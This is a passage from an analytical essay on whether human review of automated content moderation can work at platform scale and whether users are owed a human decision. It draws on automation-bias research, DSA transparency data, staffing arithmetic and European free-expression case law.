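In practice, a second reviewer helps less than calculated, because both reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same cases. The EDPS distinguishes sequential checks, in which the second reviewer sees the first's decision, from parallel checks, in which neither knows the other's view. Parallel checks come closer to the independence assumed in the calculation. In sequential checks, the second reviewer may defer to the first, much as the first deferred to the machine.

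### When nobody agrees what the error is

So far every decision has been either right or wrong. A knee surgeon can open the joint and look, but moderators have nothing equivalent.

In 2023 a news outlet in Pakistan posted a video on Facebook of a politician speaking in parliament. He described a supposed ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to control the floods of the Nile, and alluded to the hanging of public officials in Pakistan. Two of Meta's reviewers disagreed about whether the post broke the company's rules on inciting violence. Meta's experts decided to leave it up, and in 2024 the Oversight Board agreed, reading the speech as figurative.

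Both reviewers had read the same rules, but if software had deleted the video, the first would have confirmed the deletion and the second would have reversed it. An auditor would be wrong to attribute the first reviewer's decision to automation bias, because that reviewer might have reached the same conclusion without the software.

Disagreement of this kind makes error rates harder to interpret. Suppose two moderators who don't know what the software decided disagree about 8% of posts. If the platform treats one moderator's verdicts as correct and finds that its filter is wrong 5% of the time, part of that 5% reflects the moderator's own judgment. The same is true of the rate at which a reviewer is found to reverse correct decisions. Before comparing error rates, a platform should set aside the posts on which careful people disagree and report them separately. The football author's post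 would probably not be among them, since most people who knew that she was quoting her abuser would leave it up.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between moderators and language models. If the moderators' own decisions are used as the correct answers, a model counts as wrong when it reads a post better than they did. If an unhurried panel of experts provides the answers, the comparison tests a task that neither a hurried moderator nor a low-cost filter is set up to do. A fair test would also give both sides the same material, including the thread and the author's explanation. If a moderator does better because only she could see the thread, the result shows that the model needs the thread too.

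Better models also make the reviewer's task harder. If a new model cuts wrong removals from 2% to 0.5%, a reviewer who still catches 80% of them must wrongly reverse fewer than four correct removals in a thousand to correct more errors than she adds. She may also catch fewer than 80%, because the remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle. The *Augmentation or erosion?* review also raises the possibility that generative models increase automation bias, because fluent, assured language can sound more certain than the evidence warrants. It calls this plausible but not directly tested. A well-written paragraph on why a post is hateful is harder for a moderator to dismiss than a score of 0.83.

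Human moderators have an advantage only where they know or can find out something the software can't, and their working conditions often remove that advantage. The EDPS notes that large companies tend to outsource this work to subcontractors, whose staff may have seconds to judge a post and little support in dealing with violent material. Green made a similar point to the *Financial Times* about human oversight of algorithms such as Gmail's spam protection. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), the overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, and people may not be good at judging whether to ban an account anyway.

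### What improves a reviewer's chances

Training is the usual remedy, but the evidence that it works is modest. The EDPS cites research in which people who had seen a system fail during training relied on it less blindly afterwards. The clinicians in the knee study had seen such examples, yet when the software was wrong they still abandoned a correct answer about a quarter of the time. The physicians misled by the language model had all received AI training.

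A cheaper measure is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the software's result, as radiologists do in some hospitals. A platform could show moderators the post first and the software's classification afterwards, and log how often they change their minds. Moderators would still know that software had probably flagged each post in the queue, so the platform should mix in some unflagged posts.

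Explanations do not always help reviewers catch machine errors. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and their choices got worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation. In a US trial with hospital clinicians, image-based explanations did not meaningfully offset the influence of biased AI models (reported by Miliard in *JAMA research*). Other research has found that explanations reduce overreliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right. An explanation probably helps most when a reviewer can check it against the facts. For example, she can verify "the author addresses the slur to another user" by reading the thread, while "contains a slur" is of little use to her.

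Wang and colleagues suggest withholding the software's advice where it is more likely to mislead people than to correct them. They estimated that this would have cut the cases of automation bias in their study by 41.7%, but they simulated the effect from existing readings. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) studied the same remedy, partly because clinical software can be less accurate for some groups of patients. A platform could apply it to quoted slurs by sending those posts to moderators without the software's verdict. It would first have to use random samples to find out whether its software handles these posts badly.

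Reviewers' time and the way their work is organised also matter. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee a language model that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to review 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the model was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops collected opinions and did not measure how many errors participants caught, but the preference is consistent with the arithmetic above.

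None of this works if reviewers are afraid to use their authority. Thomas Dratsch, who led the mammogram experiment, believes that users who feel accountable for their own decisions are less prone to automation bias (RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*). This is hard to reconcile with Elish's worry about blame. A moderator who is held responsible for every abusive post she restores will soon stop restoring posts. Holding her responsible for the reasons she gives, and the company for giving her enough time, would be fairer and probably more effective. The Platform Work Directive partly addresses the problem by protecting reviewers from dismissal for overriding the software.

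The EDPS also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to build distrust into the institution instead of relying on reviewers to be good. Organisations would have to justify using the system at all, rotate their overseers, have several people decide together, keep each body's powers narrow, answer to the courts and publish how well the oversight performs in tests. Rotation in particular would make supervisors less likely to start judging cases the way the filter does. But the EDPS cites research suggesting that such arrangements may fail where the organisation's own norms are biased. If all the lenders on a committee put profit before fairness, for example, the committee would not decide much better than one of them alone.

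### Proof before use

Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it must justify using one for the decision in question and provide empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

This demand is reasonable, and parts of it are easy to meet. An agency can give its caseworkers a few thousand old files with known answers and count how many errors they catch. People tend to forget that the test also has to include plenty of correct decisions. Planted errors, such as AESIA's unsuitable insulin dose or the fictional weapons in airport X-rays, measure only how many errors a person catches. The reviewer who turned 20 errors into 102 would pass such a test with a score of 80%. If she wrongly reverses 1% of correct decisions,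 an agency would need about 1,000 correct decisions in the test to establish that her rate is below 1.6%.

Errors in a test should also be about as rare as they are in real work. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and a reviewer soon becomes suspicious at that rate. If only one decision in fifty is wrong, she may work a whole morning without finding an error, and her attention will drift in a way that a short test can't detect. Planting the test cases in her normal queue would give a more accurate result.

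Green's proposal is weaker on what should happen when an agency cannot provide the required proof. If the agency drops the software, its caseworkers will decide alone, and they make mistakes too. The knee clinicians were wrong in 13% of cases without help and 4% with it, even though they showed clear signs of automation bias. An agency should therefore test the software alone, the staff alone and the two together, and choose between them based on the results. Sometimes the software alone will make the fewest errors, and anyone who still wants a human to decide will then need a reason other than accuracy.

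A platform can install a new filter without public approval, and the AI Act allows a high-risk system to go on sale without proof that its human overseers catch errors. The Commission could recommend in its coming guidelines on Article 14 that providers and deployers measure how often reviewers catch errors and how often they wrongly reverse correct decisions. It could also recommend repeating the test whenever the software changes, because reviewers who helped with an earlier version may now be making results worse.

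## Whether each option can handle the volume of platform decisions

Reviewers can only catch errors in posts they have time to read, however well they do in tests. Dietrich rejects prior review for the largest social networks because he considers it impossible for people to check millions of deletions a day. Platforms now publish enough figures to test that claim, although some are poor.

### How many decisions platforms take

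Platforms send a copy of each statement of reasons, without personal details, to a public database. In early September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

Most of these decisions have little to do with speech. Maynard found in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements, almost entirely about product listings that don't belong on the marketplace. Trujillo and colleagues provide a better count for social media. They collected 630 million statements that the eight largest platforms filed for the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. They compared these with the platforms' transparency reports, published in 2026. The table converts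 their figures into daily averages.

| Platform | Statements filed per day | Own-initiative actions per day, from the platform's report | Flagged wrongly, by its own count | Violations missed, by its own count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,000,000 | 934,000 | 4% | 48% |
| TikTok | 920,000 | 1,406,000 | 2.4% | 6% |
| Pinterest | 919,000 | 1,002,000 | 4% | 7% |
| Instagram | 289,000 | 304,000 | 3% | 27% |
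| YouTube, including ads | 282,000 | 425,000 | 14% (without ads) | 99.9% (without ads) |
| Snapchat | 13,000 | 108,000 | 6% | 5% |
| X | 1,200 | 113,000 | 0.2% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 1,000 | 22,000 | 2% | 13% |

At most platforms, the figure in the third column is larger than the figure in the second, and at X it is almost a hundred times larger. It should be smaller, because the second column includes every decision a platform filed, while the third covers only actions the platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its own rules.

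TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, or 575,000 a day, and 94.1% of those removals involved no human review, according to Social Media Today. TikTok counted 97.6% of its automated decisions in the previous half-year as correct (Social Media Today's report on that period). If that rate still held in 2026, TikTok's software wrongly removed about 13,000 uploads a day.

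### The study of 439 million statements

Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, examined the same eight platforms over an earlier period. They downloaded all 439 million statements from 25 September 2023 to 25 January 2024 and compared how each platform detected content, how it decided, where the decision applied and how long it took. They also took user and moderator numbers from the platforms' transparency reports.

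Platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically, and they applied 99% of them uniformly across the EU or the European Economic Area. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported decisions that differed between countries. TikTok filed more than half of all statements and relied heavily on automated detection. YouTube also detected most content automatically but added more manual review. X reported that people made every decision, on the same day they found the content, although it mentioned automated tools in its own transparency report.

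Decisions took longer where people were involved. TikTok's median delay in France, where it detected more content manually, was over 30 days, and YouTube's sometimes exceeded 100 days. These delays are weak evidence of how fast moderators work. The database records when a user posted something and when the platform acted on it, so the delay includes any time before anyone noticed the post. A video reported after a month will show a month's delay even if a moderator deals with it in a minute. Platforms may also send the harder cases to human moderators, and those would take longer whoever decided them.

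### What the figures leave out

Platforms' labels for automation are unreliable. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports, yet Trujillo and colleagues found that neither platform had marked any statement as fully automated. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partially automated, which suggests that a person took part. In 2023 it reported 1,963 moderators, and a team of that size would have had about half a minute for each of those decisions. But in its own report, Pinterest attributes most of its actions to software alone. The Commission's 43% therefore doesn't mean that people looked at the other 57%.

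The database also leaves out the posts. Its statements don't link to the content or otherwise identify it, and none of the eight platforms in Papaevangelou and Votta's study recorded the content's language. A researcher can count how many posts a platform removed as hate speech but can't find out whether the football post was among them or whether removing it was right.

*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) suggests using the DSA's rules on data access to fill this gap. Regulators or vetted researchers would obtain the moderated posts and, because of the volume, use AI to classify them. They would then work out what each statement should have contained and compare that with the one the platform filed. This could expose missing or misleading statements, but it would be less useful for finding wrongful removals, since the checking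 software might misread a quoted slur in the same way as the filter.

Platforms choose how to measure their own error rates, and the results are sometimes close to meaningless. YouTube reported that its software for user content was 98.9% accurate, but by its own figures the software caught only 0.15% of violations. Both figures can be true if nearly all posts are harmless, because software that flags nothing is right about every harmless post.

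Meta's worldwide figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put the share of Facebook and Instagram content removed for breaking the company's rules at less than 1%. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, Meta removed less than 0.1% of content by mistake in that quarter. The second figure is a share of all content, not of removals, so if both figures were close to their limits, about one removal in ten would be wrong. With hundreds of billions of items posted in the quarter, even 0.05% would mean at least a hundred million mistakes.

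The Commission discussed these inconsistencies with platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*. The platforms said they were willing to publish the most accurate data possible. Until they do, the figures are good enough to estimate workloads to within a factor of about two, but not to rank platforms by how well they moderate.

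### A million removals at one minute each

Suppose a platform's software proposes a million removals a day and a person spends one minute reviewing each before it takes effect. A reviewer who works six productive hours a day gets through 360 posts, so the platform needs about 2,800 reviewers on duty. If the software instead removes the posts at once and 5% of the removals are appealed, about 140 reviewers can handle the 50,000 appeals. Checking a daily sample of 1,000 removals takes three reviewers.

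A million a day is realistic, since Facebook filed almost exactly that many statements a day in late 2025. Having 2,800 people on duty every day takes about 4,600 employees if each works 220 days a year. The next table applies the same assumptions to real volumes.

| Decisions to review | Per day | Employees needed at one minute each | At three minutes each | Moderators the company reported for early 2026 |
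|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative platform | 1,000,000 | 4,600 | 13,800 | – |
| TikTok, removed uploads | 575,000 | 2,600 | 7,900 | 3,738 |
| Facebook and Instagram, all statements | 1,290,000 | 5,900 | 17,800 | about 5,900 |
| All eight platforms, all statements | 3,430,000 | 15,800 | 47,400 | – |

The last column comes from Social Media Today's reports on TikTok and on Meta. If each review takes one minute, both companies already employ roughly enough moderators to look at every removal. The companies couldn't simply reassign these moderators, because they also handle users' reports and appeals, and some of Meta's cover content from outside the EU. Still, it is hard to call the task impossible when it needs about as many people as each company already has.

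One minute is probably too short for many decisions. In that time a reviewer may be able to recognise a quoted slur in a two-line post, but can't watch a ten-minute video, read the thread around a comment or look into an account. More than three quarters of Meta's statements concern accounts. At three minutes per decision, TikTok would need about twice its present staff for this task alone, and Meta three times.

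If each reviewer costs €50,000 a year, an assumed figure, the illustrative platform would pay €230 million a year for human review at one minute per post and €690 million at three. The largest companies could afford this, but they would have good reason to ask what they get for it. In the earlier example, 38,000 of the million proposed removals were wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of those errors spends about 33 minutes per error corrected. Checking only the 100,000 most doubtful removals reduces this to about six minutes. Checking clear cases can add more errors than it removes, as the earlier arithmetic on reviewers' own mistakes showed.

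Reviewing fewer decisions takes less work, so the argument hardly applies to small services. If a local forum's filter flags fifty posts a day for deletion, a volunteer could check them all in under an hour.

A platform's own policies also affect how many decisions it makes. The Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar found that Meta cut content moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 after changing its policies, according to the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*. A company that stops enforcing a rule has fewer removals for people to check, but it also leaves up the content the rule was meant to stop.

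### Removals and uploads

People may be confident that prior review can't work partly because they picture a different task, in which a person reads every post before it appears. Suppose people posted 200 billion items on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, the low end of Meta's "hundreds of billions". That is about 2.2 billion a day. Meta would need six million reviewers on duty if each item took one minute, and a million if each took ten seconds.

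It is therefore practically impossible for people to review all uploads. Reviewing removals is feasible, though costly, because the software leaves more than 99% of posts up. But this review would not catch the violations that the software misses, which are nearly half of the total by Facebook's own figures.

### Small languages

A platform can't hire a fraction of a reviewer, so staffing for small languages such as Estonian can't be calculated from volume alone. Staffing one desk around the clock, every day of the year, takes about five employees. Those five could review roughly 1,000 removals a day at a minute each, if the posts arrived evenly. Staffing a desk for each of the 24 official EU languages would take about 120 people, which is very few for a company with thousands of moderators.

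Coverage of smaller languages has nonetheless been thin. In 2024, TikTok had six moderators who spoke Estonian, about enough for one such desk, and eight who spoke Croatian, but none who spoke Maltese or Irish (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* noted the same weakness when it compared reports by Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube from December 2024 to April 2025.

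X is a clearer case of a company choosing not to cover a language. EUbusiness reported that after October 2023 X cut its moderation team by almost 20% and reduced the number of EU languages it covered from 11 to seven. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, a study based on DSA reports, found that millions of people in the EU post in languages for which their platform has no moderators. In countries where X's uncovered languages are official, those languages account for an average of 31% of tweets. The Media Leader reported that the study found similar gaps at LinkedIn and Snapchat, while YouTube, Meta and TikTok covered nearly all official languages.

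None of the four forms of oversight helps a user much if her post is in a language the platform's moderators don't speak. No moderator can approve the deletion in advance, and judging her complaint requires a translation, which may lose the irony or the quotation marks that make the post harmless. Auditors who draw a sample will face the same difficulty unless they bring people who speak the language.

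Staffing by language is hard to compare across the reports published in 2026. Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English, and X listed more English speakers than it has moderators. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators as independent of any language, without explaining what that means. Error rates by language are even less complete. Facebook and Instagram gave them for all 24 languages and X for seven, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead. Belgium has three official languages, so a single Belgian error rate doesn't show whether the filter handles Dutch worse than French.

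### Posts that wait

A platform with enough reviewers for an average day can still fall behind when removals surge. Suppose the illustrative platform can review 1.1 million removals a day, 10% more than it normally needs. After a terrorist attack or a cup final, its software proposes an extra million in one evening. The reviewers can handle only 100,000 extra posts a day, so they need ten days to clear the backlog. If they work through the queue in order, a post that arrives the next morning waits almost a day.

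The abuse stays online during that time. Even on a normal day, 962,000 posts that break the rules would stay visible throughout the six-hour wait so that 38,000 harmless ones are never removed. That delay may be acceptable for mild insults, but not for threats.

The platform could hire enough reviewers for its worst days and leave many of them idle on the others, or it could let the software remove the most dangerous kinds of post at once. The second option is much cheaper, and most platforms would presumably choose it. But then people would no longer review every decision beforehand, and somebody would have to decide which posts are too dangerous to wait for review.

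Complaints and sampling also have busy days, but a backlog there only delays corrections.

### The people who do the reviewing

Prior review would also change what moderators see. About 346 of the 360 posts each reviewer reads in a day would actually break the rules. Reviewers would spend almost the whole working day on threats, abuse and, on some teams, images of violence or of children being harmed. The EDPS has already criticised how little support moderators get with such material.

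Companies describe their support for reviewers in general terms. X's *DSA Transparency Report* mentions training and "a suite of wellness initiatives", but an outsider can't judge from this whether any of it helps. The most direct protection is to limit exposure, which requires more reviewers. If reviewers spend four hours a day on such posts instead of six, the platform needs about 4,200 on duty instead of 2,800. For a sample of 1,000 posts, the same limit means five people instead of three, and they could take turns with other staff.

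Papaevangelou and Votta argue that the public should be able to see moderators' working conditions as well as platforms' decisions. They suggest that moderators might need a law similar to the Platform Work Directive.

Companies are cutting moderation jobs. TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in August 2026, a fall of 41%, though the latest figure was 64 higher than the previous one. It has also put hundreds of moderation jobs in the United Kingdom at risk as it shifts to AI. Meta's EU moderators fell from about 7,700 to 5,900 between its two 2026 reports, and the company has outlined plans to replace moderation staff with AI.

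Users may benefit if the new software makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. But the moderators TikTok has lost since 2024 could together have reviewed about 570,000 posts a day at one minute per post, almost exactly the number of uploads it now removes daily. A company that makes such cuts can argue that human review is a poor use of money, but it can't plausibly claim that it lacks the people to do it.

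The cuts also matter for the cheaper forms of oversight, which still need skilled staff, though fewer of them. If a company dismisses its last few Croatian speakers because its filter handles Croatian well, nobody will be left to notice when the filter stops working well. Contested decisions are already a large workload: platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in the DSA's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026).

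### The options compared

The table assumes that the platform proposes a million removals a day, of which 38,000 are wrong, and that each reviewer spends one minute per post and works six productive hours a day. For uploads, it assumes that the platform removes 1% of what people post. For complaints, the lower figure applies if authors complain regardless of merit, and the higher one if those with a good case are ten times as likely to complain. The last column shows the errors among the posts reviewed, and reviewers would miss some of these.

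| Option | Posts to read per day | Reviewers on duty | Speed | Errors within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review of every upload | 100,000,000 | 278,000 | Every post waits before it appears | All wrongful removals and all missed violations |
| Prior review of every removal | 1,000,000 | 2,800 | Abuse stays up until someone reads it, for hours or days at busy times | All 38,000 wrongful removals, no missed violations |
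| Prior review of the 10% most doubtful removals | 100,000 | 280 | Doubtful posts wait, the rest come down at once | 20,000 wrongful removals |
| Real-time oversight, one supervisor per official language | Spot checks only | 72, in three shifts | Removal at once, and a faulty rule stopped within minutes or hours | Later errors of a kind that shows up as a pattern, and earlier ones if the platform reopens them |
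| Review on complaint, if 5% of authors complain | 50,000 | 140 | Removal at once, correction after days or weeks | 1,900 to 14,000 wrongful removals, and missed violations if the people who reported them also complain |
| System-wide monitoring, from a sample of removals | 1,000 | 3 | Removal at once, changes to the software after weeks or months | About 38 wrongful removals in the sample, and future errors of the same kinds |

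## Whether each user is owed a human decision

Three reviewers can read a sample of a thousand removals a day, but this leaves nearly all of that day's 38,000 wrongful removals in place. People would disagree about whether that is acceptable even if reviewers were cheap and almost always right. Suppose a good reviewer has one spare hour. She could answer twenty complaints from people whose posts are already gone, or fix a faulty rule that would otherwise delete two hundred harmless posts next week.

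People who see free expression as an individual right will say that each of the twenty has a claim on the platform, which it can't satisfy by treating other people better. Others, who consider the system as a whole, will choose the two hundred, because they think the law can require a service of this size only to keep its error rate low and spread its errors fairly.

### Freedom of expression and prior restraint

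Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information "without interference by public authority and regardless of frontiers". It has the same meaning and scope as Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty that also binds many countries outside the EU. EU judges therefore draw on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the Convention.

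A state may restrict speech to protect other people, for instance, but the restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and the reasons for it "relevant and sufficient". The main argument for an individual right to a human decision is that courts apply this test to each restriction. If the football author's post was harmless, there was no sufficient reason to delete it, even if 96% of the platform's other deletions were correct.

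European judges are especially wary of prior restraint, which stops speech before it reaches an audience. Vargas Penagos's *The digital prior restraint* applies their case law to upload filters, which screen posts before they appear. Older forms, such as book licensing and court injunctions against newspapers, require the censor to guess the effects of words the public has not yet read. They also cause delay and put the burden on the speaker to get permission or have a ban lifted. A user whose post a filter wrongly blocks faces the same delay and burden.

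In *Observer and Guardian v United Kingdom* (1991), the Strasbourg court required "the most careful scrutiny" of prior restraint, partly because even a short delay can deprive news of its value. It did not prohibit prior restraint altogether, whereas the American Convention on Human Rights largely does.

The filter in the football example deletes posts seconds after they appear, so it isn't strictly an upload filter. But Vargas Penagos also counts as prior restraint any preventive measure taken before a final ruling on whether the speech is legal, which would include deleting the user's post. Human moderators also delete posts before a court has ruled, so nearly all moderation is prior restraint on this definition. Calling a deletion prior restraint therefore doesn't explain what is wrong with leaving the decision to a machine.

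The Strasbourg court has also encouraged filtering. In *Delfi v Estonia* (2015), it accepted that a news site could be liable for hateful comments that its word filter had missed and that stayed online for six weeks. Two dissenting judges warned that a duty to remove comments the site didn't know about would amount to a blanket prior restraint. In *Sanchez v France* (2023), the court called some automatic filtering or moderation after posting "desirable" for clearly unlawful comments. Since the court encourages automatic filtering, it can hardly treat every mistake a filter makes as intolerable.

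The case law does require procedural safeguards. Vargas Penagos derives several from it: adequate reasons, a clearly limited filter, a prompt review and an enforceable result. EU law has gaps here. For instance, it has no clear rule requiring a platform to keep a deleted post while an out-of-court body considers the dispute, so an author could win after the platform has erased what she wrote.

Most of these safeguards don't depend on a human making the first decision. Book licensing was unacceptable even though human officials did it. During negotiations on the DSA, Parliament's civil liberties committee proposed human review of every removal by an upload filter and a ban on most such filters, but the final law contains neither. The argument from rights therefore supports a remedy much more strongly than it supports a human decision every time.

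### How far the right binds a private company

Dietrich observes that a host may refuse to invite someone to a garden party because she dislikes his politics, but a city council may not ban him from the market square for the same reason. Dietrich considers the largest networks closer to the square. Courts have been more cautious about treating them that way. The Convention binds states, but states must to some extent protect people's expression against private interference.

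The Strasbourg court has limited that duty in physical spaces. In *Appleby v United Kingdom* (2003), the private owner of a shopping centre refused to let campaigners collect signatures there. The court found no violation because the campaigners had other ways to reach the public. A platform could argue that the football author can also post elsewhere, although she may find few of the club's supporters there.

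She has a better argument under Article 14(4) of the DSA, which requires platforms to apply their restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' fundamental rights. Scholars disagree about whether this lets users invoke freedom of expression directly against a platform. According to Vargas Penagos, the legal scholar Mattias Wendel thinks the right itself can bind platforms independently of Article 14(4), partly because they have so much more power than their users. Users can also claim compensation under Article 54 if a platform's breach of the DSA causes them damage.

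In a study of 131 million restrictions that Vargas Penagos cites, platforms based 99.8% on their own terms and conditions and only 0.2% on illegality. Where a law effectively requires a filter, as with copyright, people can challenge the law itself. For most other removals, no state ordered the deletion, so the user has to show that the company itself has a duty to her.

### Dietrich's defence of monitoring alone

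Dietrich accepts that every unwarranted deletion violates the user's right. He still defends a system in which experts periodically correct the software and no user has a right to human review, and he gives three reasons.

He argues first that nothing better is available. No network can protect every post, and the only ways to avoid all wrongful removals are to leave hate speech online or shut the networks down. Both would be worse for free expression, since missed violations threaten it too. Even someone who cares only about rights therefore has to accept some wrongful removals and some missed violations.

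This is a convincing argument that platforms will make mistakes, but not that they may leave them uncorrected. A complaint right requires a platform to look again when someone objects, which is much less demanding than making no mistakes. On the earlier assumptions, answering 50,000 complaints a day would cost roughly €12 million a year at one minute each, or €35 million at three, a small fraction of the cost of reviewing every removal in advance.

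Facebook would probably correct far fewer of its mistakes if users couldn't complain. In the last quarter of 2024, it acted on 66.6 million pieces of content under its rules on adult nudity and sexual activity, according to a Meta report that Vargas Penagos cites. Users appealed against 3.1 million of these decisions, and Facebook restored 1.3 million items as a result. It restored only 92,700 without an appeal, about a fourteenth as many. Without appeals, Facebook might have looked harder for its own mistakes, but it would have had to find far more of them to make up the difference.

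Dietrich also argues that these errors are less grave than classical censorship. A censor bans particular people from speaking or punishes particular opinions, whereas a filter's mistakes affect most users only occasionally and arbitrarily, leaving them ample opportunity to speak. This seems right for someone who loses one holiday photo a year, but the argument depends on the errors being occasional and arbitrary.

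His third argument is that a system-wide approach allows milder measures than deletion. He says that on the classical human rights view a platform can only delete a post or leave it up, whereas a platform that manages the overall level of hate speech can also demote posts, showing them to fewer people. But the human rights test already includes checking whether a less intrusive measure would be enough, so it often favours demotion over deletion. An author whose post is demoted without their knowledge also needs a notice and a way to object at least as much as one whose post is deleted. Milder measures make each mistake less harmful, which is a good reason to use them, but platforms can use them and still give users a right to complain.

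### When the same people lose their posts

Suppose a filter wrongly deletes one in a thousand harmless posts. Someone who writes 300 posts a year will lose one about every three years. Now suppose the rate is one in fifty for a group that writes 1% of all harmless posts. A member of that group who posts just as often will lose six a year, yet the overall rate rises only from 0.1% to about 0.12%.

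For her the deletions are neither occasional nor arbitrary. If she campaigns against racism in football and the filter can't recognise quotations, she loses a post whenever she quotes racist abuse. She can still state her opinion, but she can't post the evidence for it. Dietrich concedes that a system comes closer to classical censorship the more it is biased against particular groups or opinions, but replies that monitoring is meant to find such bias so that the network can retrain the software.

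Retraining the filter helps her only once it works. If the experts report once a year, she may lose six posts before the filter improves, and his proposal gives her no right to have them restored. A right to complain would, but she would have to complain six times, and people in such groups may be less likely to complain at all. A platform could reduce that burden by having a person review her similar posts once she has won two complaints, instead of letting the filter delete them.

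People cause some errors deliberately. In 2021, while activists were filming him, a police officer in Oakland played a Taylor Swift song and told them, "I just know it can't be posted to YouTube". Vargas Penagos uses the incident to show how people can abuse copyright filters. A filter that is very accurate on average can still fail when someone with power wants it to.

Access to human review can also be unequal. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for arrangements in which a select few get human review and everyone else gets bulk automation. If a well-known footballer can get a wrongly deleted post restored with a phone call, it is hard to tell a fan that they both face the same small risk.

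The demand that errors be spread fairly is also somewhat imprecise. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that the common measures of false positives can't all be equal across groups at once. In the next example, the filter deletes 80% of abusive posts and 1% of harmless ones in both groups, but people in group A post more abuse.

| Group | Abusive posts | Harmless posts | Abusive posts deleted | Harmless posts deleted | Share of deletions that are wrong |
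|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 9,000 | 800 | 90 | 10% |
| B | 200 | 9,800 | 160 | 98 | 38% |

The filter deletes 1% of harmless posts in both groups, but more than a third of its deletions in group B are mistakes, compared with a tenth in group A. To reduce the share of mistakes in group B to a tenth while still catching 80% of its abusive posts, the platform could delete only 18 of the group's 9,800 harmless posts. Harmless posts in group A would then be more than five times as likely to be deleted as those in group B. Anyone who wants the law to require errors to be spread evenly has to choose which of these inequalities to accept. A reviewer who reads one complaint doesn't face that choice, because she only has to decide whether that post broke the rules.

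### Whether it has to be a human

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. He writes mainly about states that use software to hand out benefits or impose burdens. Since people design all such software, he thinks the right makes sense only if it requires human judgement after the software has classified someone.

He argues that accuracy is a poor basis for the right. American courts treat accuracy as a property of a whole procedure, and even in death penalty cases the Supreme Court has avoided recognising a personal right to a true verdict. If software makes fewer mistakes than people, accuracy is a reason to use the software. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose the pipes were right far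 less often.

Huq is also sceptical that people have an interest in taking part in a decision regardless of its outcome, noting that even criminal defendants usually act through a lawyer. He doubts that individuals can correct an imbalance of power between themselves and a large organisation by invoking a right, and he considers frequent audits a more dependable check on automation bias.

But he also retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into her case. An audit might have improved the software for later applicants without anyone reopening her application.

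Taylor's case shows why someone has to review the decision, but not why the reviewer has to be human. The football author needs a reviewer who will consider her explanation and the thread around her post, and a current language model can do both. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that the usual argument for replacing flawed humans neglects the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. Their objection is persuasive for a judge sentencing someone, but less so for a moderator with thirty seconds per post, who has little time for moral reflection.

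A better reply is that Huq himself excludes decisions with an ethical or normative component, which he didn't expect machines to handle in the foreseeable future. Models have improved greatly since 2020, but deciding whether a joke demeans a minority is still partly a moral judgement, on which careful people disagree. His argument therefore applies more easily to spam and copies of banned videos than to irony or reclaimed insults.

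He also observes that software needs a fully specified goal, whereas a person can leave a rule open and adapt it. Suppose the author complains that the platform's rule on slurs makes no exception for victims who report abuse. Software that applies the rule correctly will reject her complaint. A person with enough authority could see that the rule is wrong, make an exception and tell the policy team. Huq thinks institutions can build in this flexibility elsewhere. A platform could do so by having staff review its rules regularly, though they would need to hear from people like her.

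Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a human one, which people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the software must meet common industry standards and not rely on flawed training data. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his position as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, goes further and concludes that the GDPR's version of the right has failed on every justification, from accuracy to dignity. He wants the law to foster human agency by other means.

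Under Huq's proposal, the football author could argue in court that nobody had tested the filter properly on quotations. To show this, she would need error rates that platforms seldom publish in enough detail. If the filter met the standard, she would lose, even if everyone in court agreed that her post was harmless. Focusing on the system means accepting that result, which someone who believes in individual rights can't do.

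### Complaints and monitoring together

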